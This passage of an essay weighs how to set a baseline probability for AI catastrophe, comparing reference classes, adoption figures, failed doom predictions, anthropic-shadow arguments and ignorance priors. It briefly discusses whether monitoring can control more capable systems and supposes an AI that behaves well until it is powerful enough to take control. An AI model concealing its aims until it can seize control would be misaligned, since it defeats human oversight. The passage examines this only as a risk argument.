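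A year before the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that no reference class could give a probability of human extinction from AI. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) ranks forecasts by how closely the new case resembles past ones. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for insurance. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that even Greece's possible exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

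They reject three reference classes that people have tried: animal extinctions, transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that kill large numbers of people. They consider extinction from AI far more unusual than any of these. In their view, none of the three is evidence about whether someone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

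Astronomers can estimate the chance of an enormous asteroid impact, which nobody has ever seen, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing similar for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government. They add that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. When a reader discounts a long argument about AI risk, the first quantity is how much she distrusts the argument, and the second is her baseline. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, any baseline for AI catastrophe, even a low one, is a personal judgement.

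The 2024 and 2025 essays are consistent if they use history for different purposes, even though the first dismisses the Industrial Revolution as a guide and the second relies on it. The 2024 essay allows that past breakthroughs offer qualitative insights. The 2025 essay uses factories and the internet to explain how organisations take up new tools, which has happened many times. But someone who accepts both essays cannot then argue that normal technologies have never wiped people out, so the chance that AI will is one in 10,000. According to the 2024 essay, that class of past technologies cannot provide such a number.

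Governments that refuse to name a number still need one, however. A government that decides against restricting AI is treating the risk as low enough to accept, whatever it says about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should favour resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with many kinds of shock. They also call their framework a "historically grounded default" against which to compare more dramatic accounts. A default that people hold until someone argues them out of it serves as a baseline, even without a number.

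The AI Futures Project, a Californian research group, disputes the idea that AI risk is uniquely hard to estimate. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans at nearly everything within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the 2025 essay, discusses nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as less speculative than runaway AI. One nuclear conflict in 80 years gives a base rate, but no sensible forecaster would stick to it if a president announced an attack on live television. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group admits that AI is harder to forecast, but considers the difference one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly written in 2024 that the lack of a reference class is "a matter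 of degree, not kind".

The group also recalls a disagreement that the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. Some people, whom he called growthers, extrapolated from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others, the base-raters, thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. The growthers were right. This is one case, picked after the outcome was known, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as an example on the other side. It still shows how a base-rater can go wrong. Pandemics had happened before, so a reference class that justified serious concern was available, but the base-raters used a broader, less alarming one.

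### What the adoption figures show

Slow adoption is the premise with the most data, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it. These are some of the figures they exchanged in 2025.

| What the figure measures | Result | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| American adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Share of American work hours involving it, from the same study | 0.5–3.5% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
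| ChatGPT users who used a "thinking" model on a given day, almost a year after release | Under 1% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 11% in 2023, 12% in 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors who had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | AI Futures Project |
| Legal professionals using AI | 19% to 79% in a year | AI Futures Project |

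The percentages are mostly high for people who use AI at all and low for hours of use or more demanding uses, so both sides can be right about the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish making a product available from people learning to use it well. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, by which time curious people had already tried it.

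The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. It also expects the boldest adopters to set the pace, not the hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor studied. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly slow them.

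If that is right, national surveys cover the wrong people. They are good evidence about how soon AI will change ordinary jobs, but they reveal little about what happens inside a few companies that use AI to build better AI. More recent evidence from those companies favours the AI Futures Project. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, says that the coding tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. But code is only one part of research, and this figure does not show how much faster the research goes.

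The same reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. But it objects to their moving from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies", and from there to "AI is normal". Neither step follows. A change could take fifty years and still be unlike anything before it.

### Whether the limits will hold

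The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection to the self-driving example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving does not inherently take two decades to learn. The group attributes the long delay to how much data current systems need, and sees no reason why future systems should need as much. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a better design cannot remove the most important bottlenecks, because they lie outside the machine, in regulations, institutions and the need to try things in the real world. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could help remove even those, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

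This disagreement explains why the two sides attach such different importance to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. The AI Futures Project expects it to begin within two to ten years and to make most current claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay, because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. In a footnote to their guide, however, they say they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

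Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think humans are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares these predictions with earlier claims about chess. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat the computer Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won by four to two, then lost the rematch a year later. For years afterwards, Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped.

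Narayanan and Kapoor had already set chess aside because it rewards huge amounts of fast calculation, and they don't think forecasting does. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives a counterexample from biology, where speed was not the obstacle. People's predictions of protein shapes levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. So the best humans can be far from the best possible performance at an important task, though this does not show that they are in forecasting or persuasion.

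Whether ordinary control will be enough depends on how capable the systems become. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that control does not seem particularly hard, even without solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring are valuable while systems are roughly as capable as people, but compares using them on more capable systems to using an ordinary password against a national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies do not rely on technical security alone, because their own staff might be working for the enemy.

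Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the group point by point. They attributed its reply to Scott Alexander and thought he mostly talked past them, because the two sides have different ideas about how technology affects society. For example, Alexander had argued that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be the best possible forecasters. They answered that human intelligence is special because people master tools, not because of their biology, so human ability improves as the tools do. They also said they were arguing that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

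That answer makes the thesis more modest and less reassuring. A reader can accept that AI deserves the same treatment electricity got, at least for now, without concluding that it will be as harmless.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the others together and written the first draft. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that AI will not be a normal technology if someone develops and deploys such systems within the next decade.

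They still disagreed about whether that will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. They think developers cannot build it in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would slow its development. They added that their framework might still be helpful if strong AGI came gradually in this way.

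Benchmark scores could not settle the disagreement, because both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on almost every benchmark then in use, perhaps even those with "AGI" in their names. High scores would fit the rapid progress forecast in *AI 2027*, but they would also fit the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected such scores and had warned that a benchmark does not show whether AI can do a job.

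They agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but this prediction already looks doubtful. In 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cited OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so this may be weak evidence about the rest of science, but it suggests that even the side expecting faster progress was too cautious on this point.

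More practical tests would be fairer to Narayanan and Kapoor. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Similarly, none of the joint statement's authors would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

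### More capable species

Proponents often begin with the history of species rather than technologies. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas, though much stronger than we are, now survive only as long as we let them. Many large mammals disappeared from Australia and the Americas after people arrived, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe and Asia. If AI systems become more capable than people in the way that people are more capable than gorillas, this record looks ominous.

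Hundreds of species have died out because of humans, but since humans are a single new arrival, these extinctions amount to only one clear case of what happens when a far more capable species appears. Researchers also dispute how much a changing climate contributed to the loss of the large mammals. And the Neanderthals did not vanish entirely, because they had children with modern humans and many people alive today carry some of their DNA.

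A more important difference is that gorillas did not build us. Natural selection gave humans a desire for food, territory and children, regardless of what gorillas would have preferred. AI developers choose what to train a system on, test the result and can discard it. This should make a dangerous competitor less likely, to the extent that training gives systems the goals their makers intended. But the joint statement says that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. How well the comparison with gorillas holds therefore depends on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones.

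Humans caused many extinctions without intending to, by clearing forests for crops and by carrying rats on their ships to islands where birds nested on the ground. Proponents of AI risk arguments conclude that a capable AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. But the island birds died out because they had never met a predator like the rats, not because the rats were clever, so this kind of extinction is poor evidence about the power of intelligence.

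Extinction may also be the wrong outcome to count. Gorillas still exist, and so do most mammals, but humans decide how much land they have. If the same thing happened to people permanently, it could be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

### Counting the cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to put numbers on these comparisons. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and he had to judge which cases to include and how to weight them. The table gives his rounded results for three classes. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the figures together and takes a root, which gives very low figures more influence.

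| Class | What he estimated | Lowest to highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

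Whether the species class looks better or worse than the invention class depends on which of the two averages is used. Much of the spread within the species class comes from the choice of which species to count. Humans are exceptional, so a rate based on humans alone is high, while a rate that includes all the other capable species that have evolved is much lower.

The figures for inventions may surprise a skeptic, since no invention has ever caused human extinction. They come from Freitas-Groff's Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, this prior gives the next threatening invention a 0.5/(n + 1) probability of causing extinction. That is 6.25% with seven past inventions and 0.61% with 81, roughly the ends of his range. The probability therefore depends on how many past inventions a person considers threatening, and he describes that list as subjective. To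 reach 0.1% by this formula, a skeptic would need about 500 threatening inventions. She could also start from a prior that favours very low rates, but then her low baseline would come partly from that prior and not from history.

The fact that no past invention has ended humanity is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of 81 inventions had carried a 2% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have had about a 19% chance of surviving them all. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider's safety case weakens this evidence further.

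Freitas-Groff combined his classes in different ways and arrived at priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 of between one in 10,000 and one in six. His averages ran from about 0.03% to 4%. The averages for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control were much higher, at about 16–26%. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control, should fall between the two.

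He also discusses the complaint that this method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its favourite class. He finds the complaint informative but not very damaging, because the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to get a high or low number. Someone who gives more weight to humanity's effect on other animals should be more worried about AI.

### Changes in the growth rate

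The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a third kind of precedent. He divides the history of the human economy into periods of roughly steady growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years after farming spread, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth became roughly 250 times faster at the first change and at least 60 times faster at the second. If AI caused another speedup of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

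Two changes are very little to generalise from, and the estimates for early humans are necessarily crude. Growth rates also don't measure the probability of catastrophe. Farmers took over most of the land that hunter-gatherers had lived on, while industrial growth eventually made most people's descendants much richer, so the precedents differ even in who benefited.

The class is still useful because it and the technology class both include the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor see the Industrial Revolution as a change that took decades and left people in charge of their machines. On Hanson's scale, it was a sudden break after thousands of years of slow growth. Both descriptions are accurate, so a skeptic cannot rule out such a break from AI just by comparing it to the steam engine.

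### The theory inside each class

People choose a reference class by deciding which features of AI matter, and that requires a theory of what AI is. Those who group AI with electricity treat it as a tool, whose effects all depend on people deciding to use it, while others group it with new species and treat it as an agent that pursues its own goals and competes for resources. In his comparison, Hanson treats AI as a new source of labour, which can speed up economic growth by doing what only people could do before.

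Other theories lead to other reference classes. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) reject grand visions of AGI and propose understanding AI as a social technology. Freitas-Groff's class of governments and corporations partly fits this idea, since such organisations are more capable than any individual. They control a large share of the world's resources, about 20% on his average, but they consist of people and need people to function. Deaths caused by AI so far could also serve as a baseline. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects this would give a very low probability of extinction, but notes that it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people fear.

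*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to using electricity as the baseline. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, whereas AI imitates the mind itself. It also cites the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a man who has never seen a larger river thinks a little one is mighty. Someone who has only seen gradual change may likewise assume that all change is gradual, and by that reasoning nothing could ever be more transformative than what came before. The warning is fair but easy to overuse. Every new technology differs from earlier ones in some respect. If any difference were enough to dismiss a reference class, we could never learn anything from history, so the difference has to be one that affects the outcome.

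The joint statement says both sides think it would matter whether strong AGI arrives within a decade. Suppose two readers agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't, but one puts the chance of it arriving by then at 60% and the other at 5%. In this invented example, their baselines are about 6% and 0.6%, so people can differ tenfold over a baseline without disagreeing about the lessons of either kind of history.

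It is difficult to use a reference class as a neutral baseline after rejecting a long argument about AI risk. Carlsmith's first premise is about whether very capable systems will become possible and affordable, which is close to the question of whether AI belongs with past technologies or with more capable species. A reader who distrusts his argument because she doubts such systems are coming has a reason to class AI with electricity, but one who distrusts it because its terms are vague or its audience selected itself does not. She must still decide how likely AI is to become comparable to a more capable species.

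## The record of failed doom predictions

A skeptic can avoid deciding what kind of thing AI is by looking at the record of past doom predictions instead of past technologies. People have often wrongly forecast that some invention or trend would ruin the world. If the people who warn about AI resemble those earlier forecasters, their forecast will probably fail too, so it deserves a low starting probability.

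*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, discusses a short version of this argument by Ryan Briggs. He pointed out that many people have predicted that superhuman beings would end the world or completely upend it, and that as far as anyone knows these predictions have always failed. One response is that today's arguments are more sophisticated than the old ones, but people who believed the old arguments may well have thought the same about theirs.

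Ben Landau-Taylor gives a longer version in his April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. The fear spread only after the First World War, when writers and politicians expected the weapons of the next war to destroy civilisation. Since then, the public has worried about nuclear explosions, fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

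Landau-Taylor thinks most of these fears developed the same way. Someone describes a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and is usually right about that. Then people argue, on much weaker grounds, that the process will go that far within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and film-makers spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a disaster, the public loses interest, though often nobody has refuted the original argument.

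The track-record argument is strongest as a claim about where such predictions come from. If stories of technological doom always find an audience, writers will supply them whether or not the danger is real, so a new one is hardly evidence of danger (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Some of the history fits this. Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in the 1970s, later helped to lead the campaign about nuclear winter. Engineered pandemics never caused comparable public anxiety, which Landau-Taylor attributes partly to the causes that the most capable activists happened to choose. But people began to fear new weapons just after a war in which such weapons had killed millions, as we would expect if they were responding to real danger.

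Landau-Taylor does not conclude that AI is safe. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to require an argument that covers every step from "possible in principle" to "soon". He also accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time. This weakens the inference from past failures, because repeated warnings about a growing danger can be wrong many times before one is right.

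### Three kinds of prediction

Lists of failed predictions often mix religious dates for the end of the world, public alarm over new technologies, and expert warnings that specify a mechanism, even though these have very different records.

Religious predictions have the clearest record of failure. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, predicted that the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven, would happen on 21 May 2011. After that day passed, he changed the date to 21 October. Another predicted date for the Rapture passed in September 2025. These predictions gave a date but no physical mechanism, so their failure is good evidence against calculating dates from scripture but little evidence about radiation or computer programs. Landau-Taylor sets such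 religious movements aside because their members expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, though he finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar to those in the movements he includes.

Public alarm over new technologies has a more mixed record. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, describes two American protest movements of the 1950s that both accused the authorities of exposing everyone to small doses of a poison. One opposed adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Its members blamed fluoride for kidney trouble, miscarriages and susceptibility to communism. Mazur thinks health officials were reckless to promote fluoridation in 1951 with so little data, but by the 1990s scientists could make a much better case that it was safe.

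The other movement opposed testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because fallout put radioactive strontium into milk. The chemist Linus Pauling thought a series of tests with 10 megatons of fission might kill 100,000 people. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed in 1963 to stop such tests, so nobody found out what several more decades of them would have done.

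Experts who named a mechanism have been right about some grave dangers. From 1925 the American doctor Harrison Martland warned that minute amounts of radium could kill. About 800 young women in New Jersey had painted watch dials with radium paint, shaping their brushes with their tongues, and by 1931, according to Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of them were dead. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC use. Mazur gives CFCs as an example of a hazard that scientists now broadly accept as real.

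Other experts gave a mechanism for the disaster they predicted and were wrong. Ehrlich expected the population to outgrow the food supply, but harvests grew faster. In 1976 American health officials feared an epidemic of swine flu and began vaccinating the country. According to Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in a European Environment Agency report, the epidemic never came and the response itself led to some deaths.

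When a prediction describes a mechanism, people can also try to fix the problem, and their success can make the warning look like a false alarm. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newer blog, complained that people now cite this problem and the ozone layer as examples of experts warning about things that didn't happen. Another reader had expected serious damage because roughly half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and still didn't know why they had barely suffered. Perhaps the makers of their software had already fixed it. Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell how large a disaster the repairs prevented.

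Some doom predictions cannot be counted as failures because their conditions were never met. The theory of nuclear winter holds that soot from cities burned in a large nuclear war would block sunlight for years and cause famine. Nobody has fought such a war, so the world's survival does not refute the theory. By contrast, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Aircraft did destroy whole cities in that war, but European civilisation survived, so he was wrong.

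Landau-Taylor has to argue against that theory on scientific grounds. He says that smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models implied. Counting failed predictions was supposed to make such arguments about the mechanism unnecessary. Warnings about AI are mostly conditional too, since they concern systems more capable than today's. Landau-Taylor notes that the most careful people giving these warnings avoid committing to a date, so events never prove them wrong. People who are honestly unsure of the date would do the same, though it may look evasive.

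### Counting false alarms

Even a list of similar predictions proves little if someone hand-picked the examples. Alexander made this complaint in 2024 on Astral Codex Ten, after reading a thread about people who had once feared coffee. He gave the name "coffeepocalypse" to the argument that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and it turned out fine. He compared this to arguing that AI is a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

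Alexander looked for a better argument behind the appeal to failed doom predictions. He considered that people might mean most technologies turn out well, but they make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might instead mean that the world never ends, but people who feared overpopulation mostly expected mass death rather than extinction, and wars and plagues have killed on that scale. Alexander noticed the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Russell tells the story to make people less sure that superintelligence is impossible, but one expert's mistake refutes only those who claim to be completely certain.

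The coffee story might also be meant to recall many other false alarms, such as panics about marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answered that people can just as easily recall dangers that hardly anyone took seriously in time, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use the heuristic, a skeptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought nobody had done this and that it might be impossible. He added that even the fear of coffee was not so foolish, because kings and queens had worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and he thought some did.

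Alexander's readers suggested better versions of the heuristic. One proposed that most threats come to nothing when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. Another thought that the typical false alarm comes from prominent people who barely understand the subject, but conceded that this does not fit Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, three leading AI researchers who have warned about AI. Both versions depend on who gives the warning, so they cannot justify assigning the same low probability to every warning.

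*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that past pessimists often foresaw real losses that later generations stopped minding. It gives the examples that people no longer recite poetry as they used to, sing together for entertainment or let children roam alone, and says the ancients would probably think modern lives much poorer as a result. A commenter replied with predictions that had failed, including the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would lead to satanism, and objected that picking successes is as poor a method as picking failures. The commenter added that skeptics claim people are biased towards expecting the apocalypse, and that rebutting this requires an unbiased sample. Another commenter objected that the essay's examples were about moral decline and had little to do with extinction.

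Partial counts exist for threats to health. Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, listed by an earlier researcher, and compared the original warnings with later science. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. Isolated warnings were also true more often than those that arrived amid other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Mazur notes that Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides such as DDT, was not working at a scientific institution.

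Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. In about a third they found evidence of a real risk, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms. But they counted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists could later be highly confident that it did not exist. This excludes alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which are the kind skeptics have in mind. Four in 88 is therefore not the rate of false alarms, but the result is a good reason to check any list of them before relying on it.

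Both counts start from alarms that people raised, so they leave out harmful technologies that nobody warned about and harmless ones that worried nobody. A reader needs both kinds of case to judge how well warnings predict harm.

### How much a warning is worth

As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 technologies do grave harm. Warnings preceded 15 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

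| | Grave harm | No grave harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 15 | 98 | 113 |
| Nobody warned | 5 | 882 | 887 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 113 warnings, 98 (87%) were false alarms. The other 15 were about technologies that did cause grave harm, so a warning still raises the chance of such harm from 2% to 13%. Without a warning, the chance is only about 0.6%. Warnings preceded 75% of the harmful technologies and 10% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 7.5.

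The warnings would be uninformative if people warned about harmless technologies at the same rate as harmful ones, which would mean 735 warnings about the 980 harmless ones. In that case 98% of warnings would be false alarms, and a warning would leave the chance of harm at 2%. Warnings can therefore be useful even if 87% of them are false alarms, because 98% of all the technologies are harmless. To show that warnings are uninformative, a skeptic has to show that the two rates are about the same, which a list of failed predictions can't do.

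In the example, a reader who knows that people have warned about a technology, but hasn't yet looked at their reasons, should start with a prior of 13%. If she then finds that the reasons are bad, she should go lower, perhaps most of the way back to 2%. She has no reason to start at 2% and then discount the warning again because most warnings fail, since the 13% already accounts for that.

The ratio for real warnings about AI could be much lower than 7.5. If "grave harm" means existential catastrophe, the first column of the table is empty because no technology has caused one, so nobody can measure how often warnings precede such an event.

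### Predictions nobody could survive to record

Anyone who checks earlier predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, because nobody would be left to check if one had come true. The record would look the same even if some forecasters were very good and had good grounds for concern.

Survival still counts against forecasters who were confident. If twenty hypothetical forecasters had each correctly given a 50% chance of extinction from a separate cause, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving all twenty. So the world's survival discredits people who were sure it would end by a certain date, but it would barely count against a single estimate like Carlsmith's 5%, even after the deadline had passed. Using an unbroken run of survival to estimate the probability for the next case, as the rule of succession does, also requires a prior.

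In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued more generally that survival misleads people about risk. In their example, retold here with planets, each of 1,000 Earth-like planets has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets where people can study their past, only one in 11 had an eruption. People judging from those records would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it is really 50%.

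The deadlier the event, the larger this gap becomes. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history. They called the part of the past that observers cannot see the anthropic shadow. It is the effect that Tegmark and Bostrom had found in the collider's safety case and corrected for in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*

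Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that the historical record is misleading. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel.

Suppose people look back over 11 such periods and find one eruption. If the chance of an eruption were 50% in each period, survivors would typically find about one eruption in 11 periods, but only 0.14% of planets would still have survivors. If the chance were one in 11, 39% would. Surviving all 11 periods with exactly one eruption is about 72 times as probable at the lower rate. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses is also about 72 times as probable if the chance of heads is one in 11 rather than 50%, so the deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the comparison.

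Thomas argues that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. He imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, while a human could not. But if both know the same history, he sees no reason for them to estimate the danger differently. His argument needs a premise, which he expects to be controversial, about how to reason when a chance event affects the number of observers. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, defends a similar view more tentatively. Its author thinks simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine, but worries about having missed something, because many smart people accept the anthropic shadow argument.

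This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, and thought it was generally hard to learn about human-made dangers from deep history. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is good evidence that natural dangers are small and some evidence that past technologies were not very dangerous, but a new technology may differ from them.

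Skeptics have another reply that holds even if the anthropic shadow is real. The shadow completely hides only events that leave no observers. If technology had often brought humanity close to extinction, there should also have been disasters that killed a tenth or half of the world's people, with survivors to describe them. No technological disaster has been that large. Even the Second World War, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, killed about 7% of Europe's population, mostly with bullets and artillery shells.

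Near misses would also be visible, and nuclear weapons have produced some. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Incidents like this suggest that luck is part of the reason there has been no nuclear war, so anyone who counts the absence of nuclear war as evidence of safety should also take the near misses into account.

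The absence of smaller disasters is most reassuring for dangers that come in many sizes, such as wars and epidemics, because small ones usually happen far more often than large ones. For AI, this absence is reassuring if lesser disasters, such as the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, would probably come first, but much less so if a system could behave well until it was powerful enough to take control.

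## Baselines from ignorance

A reader can count cases among past technologies, more capable species or failed predictions, but she first has to decide which cases resemble AI. She might prefer to avoid that decision and start from no information, using an ignorance prior. People usually build one with the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

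In the purest case of a baseline from ignorance, given by Alexander (2023) in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, someone who knows neither word in "bloxors are greeblic" should give the claim a 50% probability. A claim about AI catastrophe is different, because people understand the words and know something about the subject. Treating it the same way also leads to contradictions. The first existential catastrophe might come from AI, an engineered disease or nuclear war. Giving each of these claims 50% because it is either true or false makes a total of 150%, although at most one of them can be true.

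### Dividing up the possibilities

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. We know nothing else about the cubes. How likely is the next one to have sides of half a metre or less? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could just as well treat every face area up to one square metre as equally likely. A half-metre cube has faces of a quarter of a square metre, so the answer becomes 1/4. Treating every volume as equally likely gives 1/8, even though we have learned nothing more about the cubes.

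In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant said that all bets are off once a transformative AI appears, so survival deserves no special status and its chance is 50%. Another replied that no particular number of survivors deserves special status either. If every number from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely, the chance of exactly zero is almost nothing. Even with today's eight billion people as the maximum, it is about one in eight billion. In a third version, each person has a separate 50% chance of surviving, so about half of humanity survives and extinction is again practically impossible. The second participant didn't believe these alternatives, but couldn't see how their structure differed from that of the original argument.

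The first participant answered that an AI killing exactly half of humanity makes little sense, because major upheavals have often wiped out whole species. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge about extinctions, so the 50% is no longer an ignorance prior.

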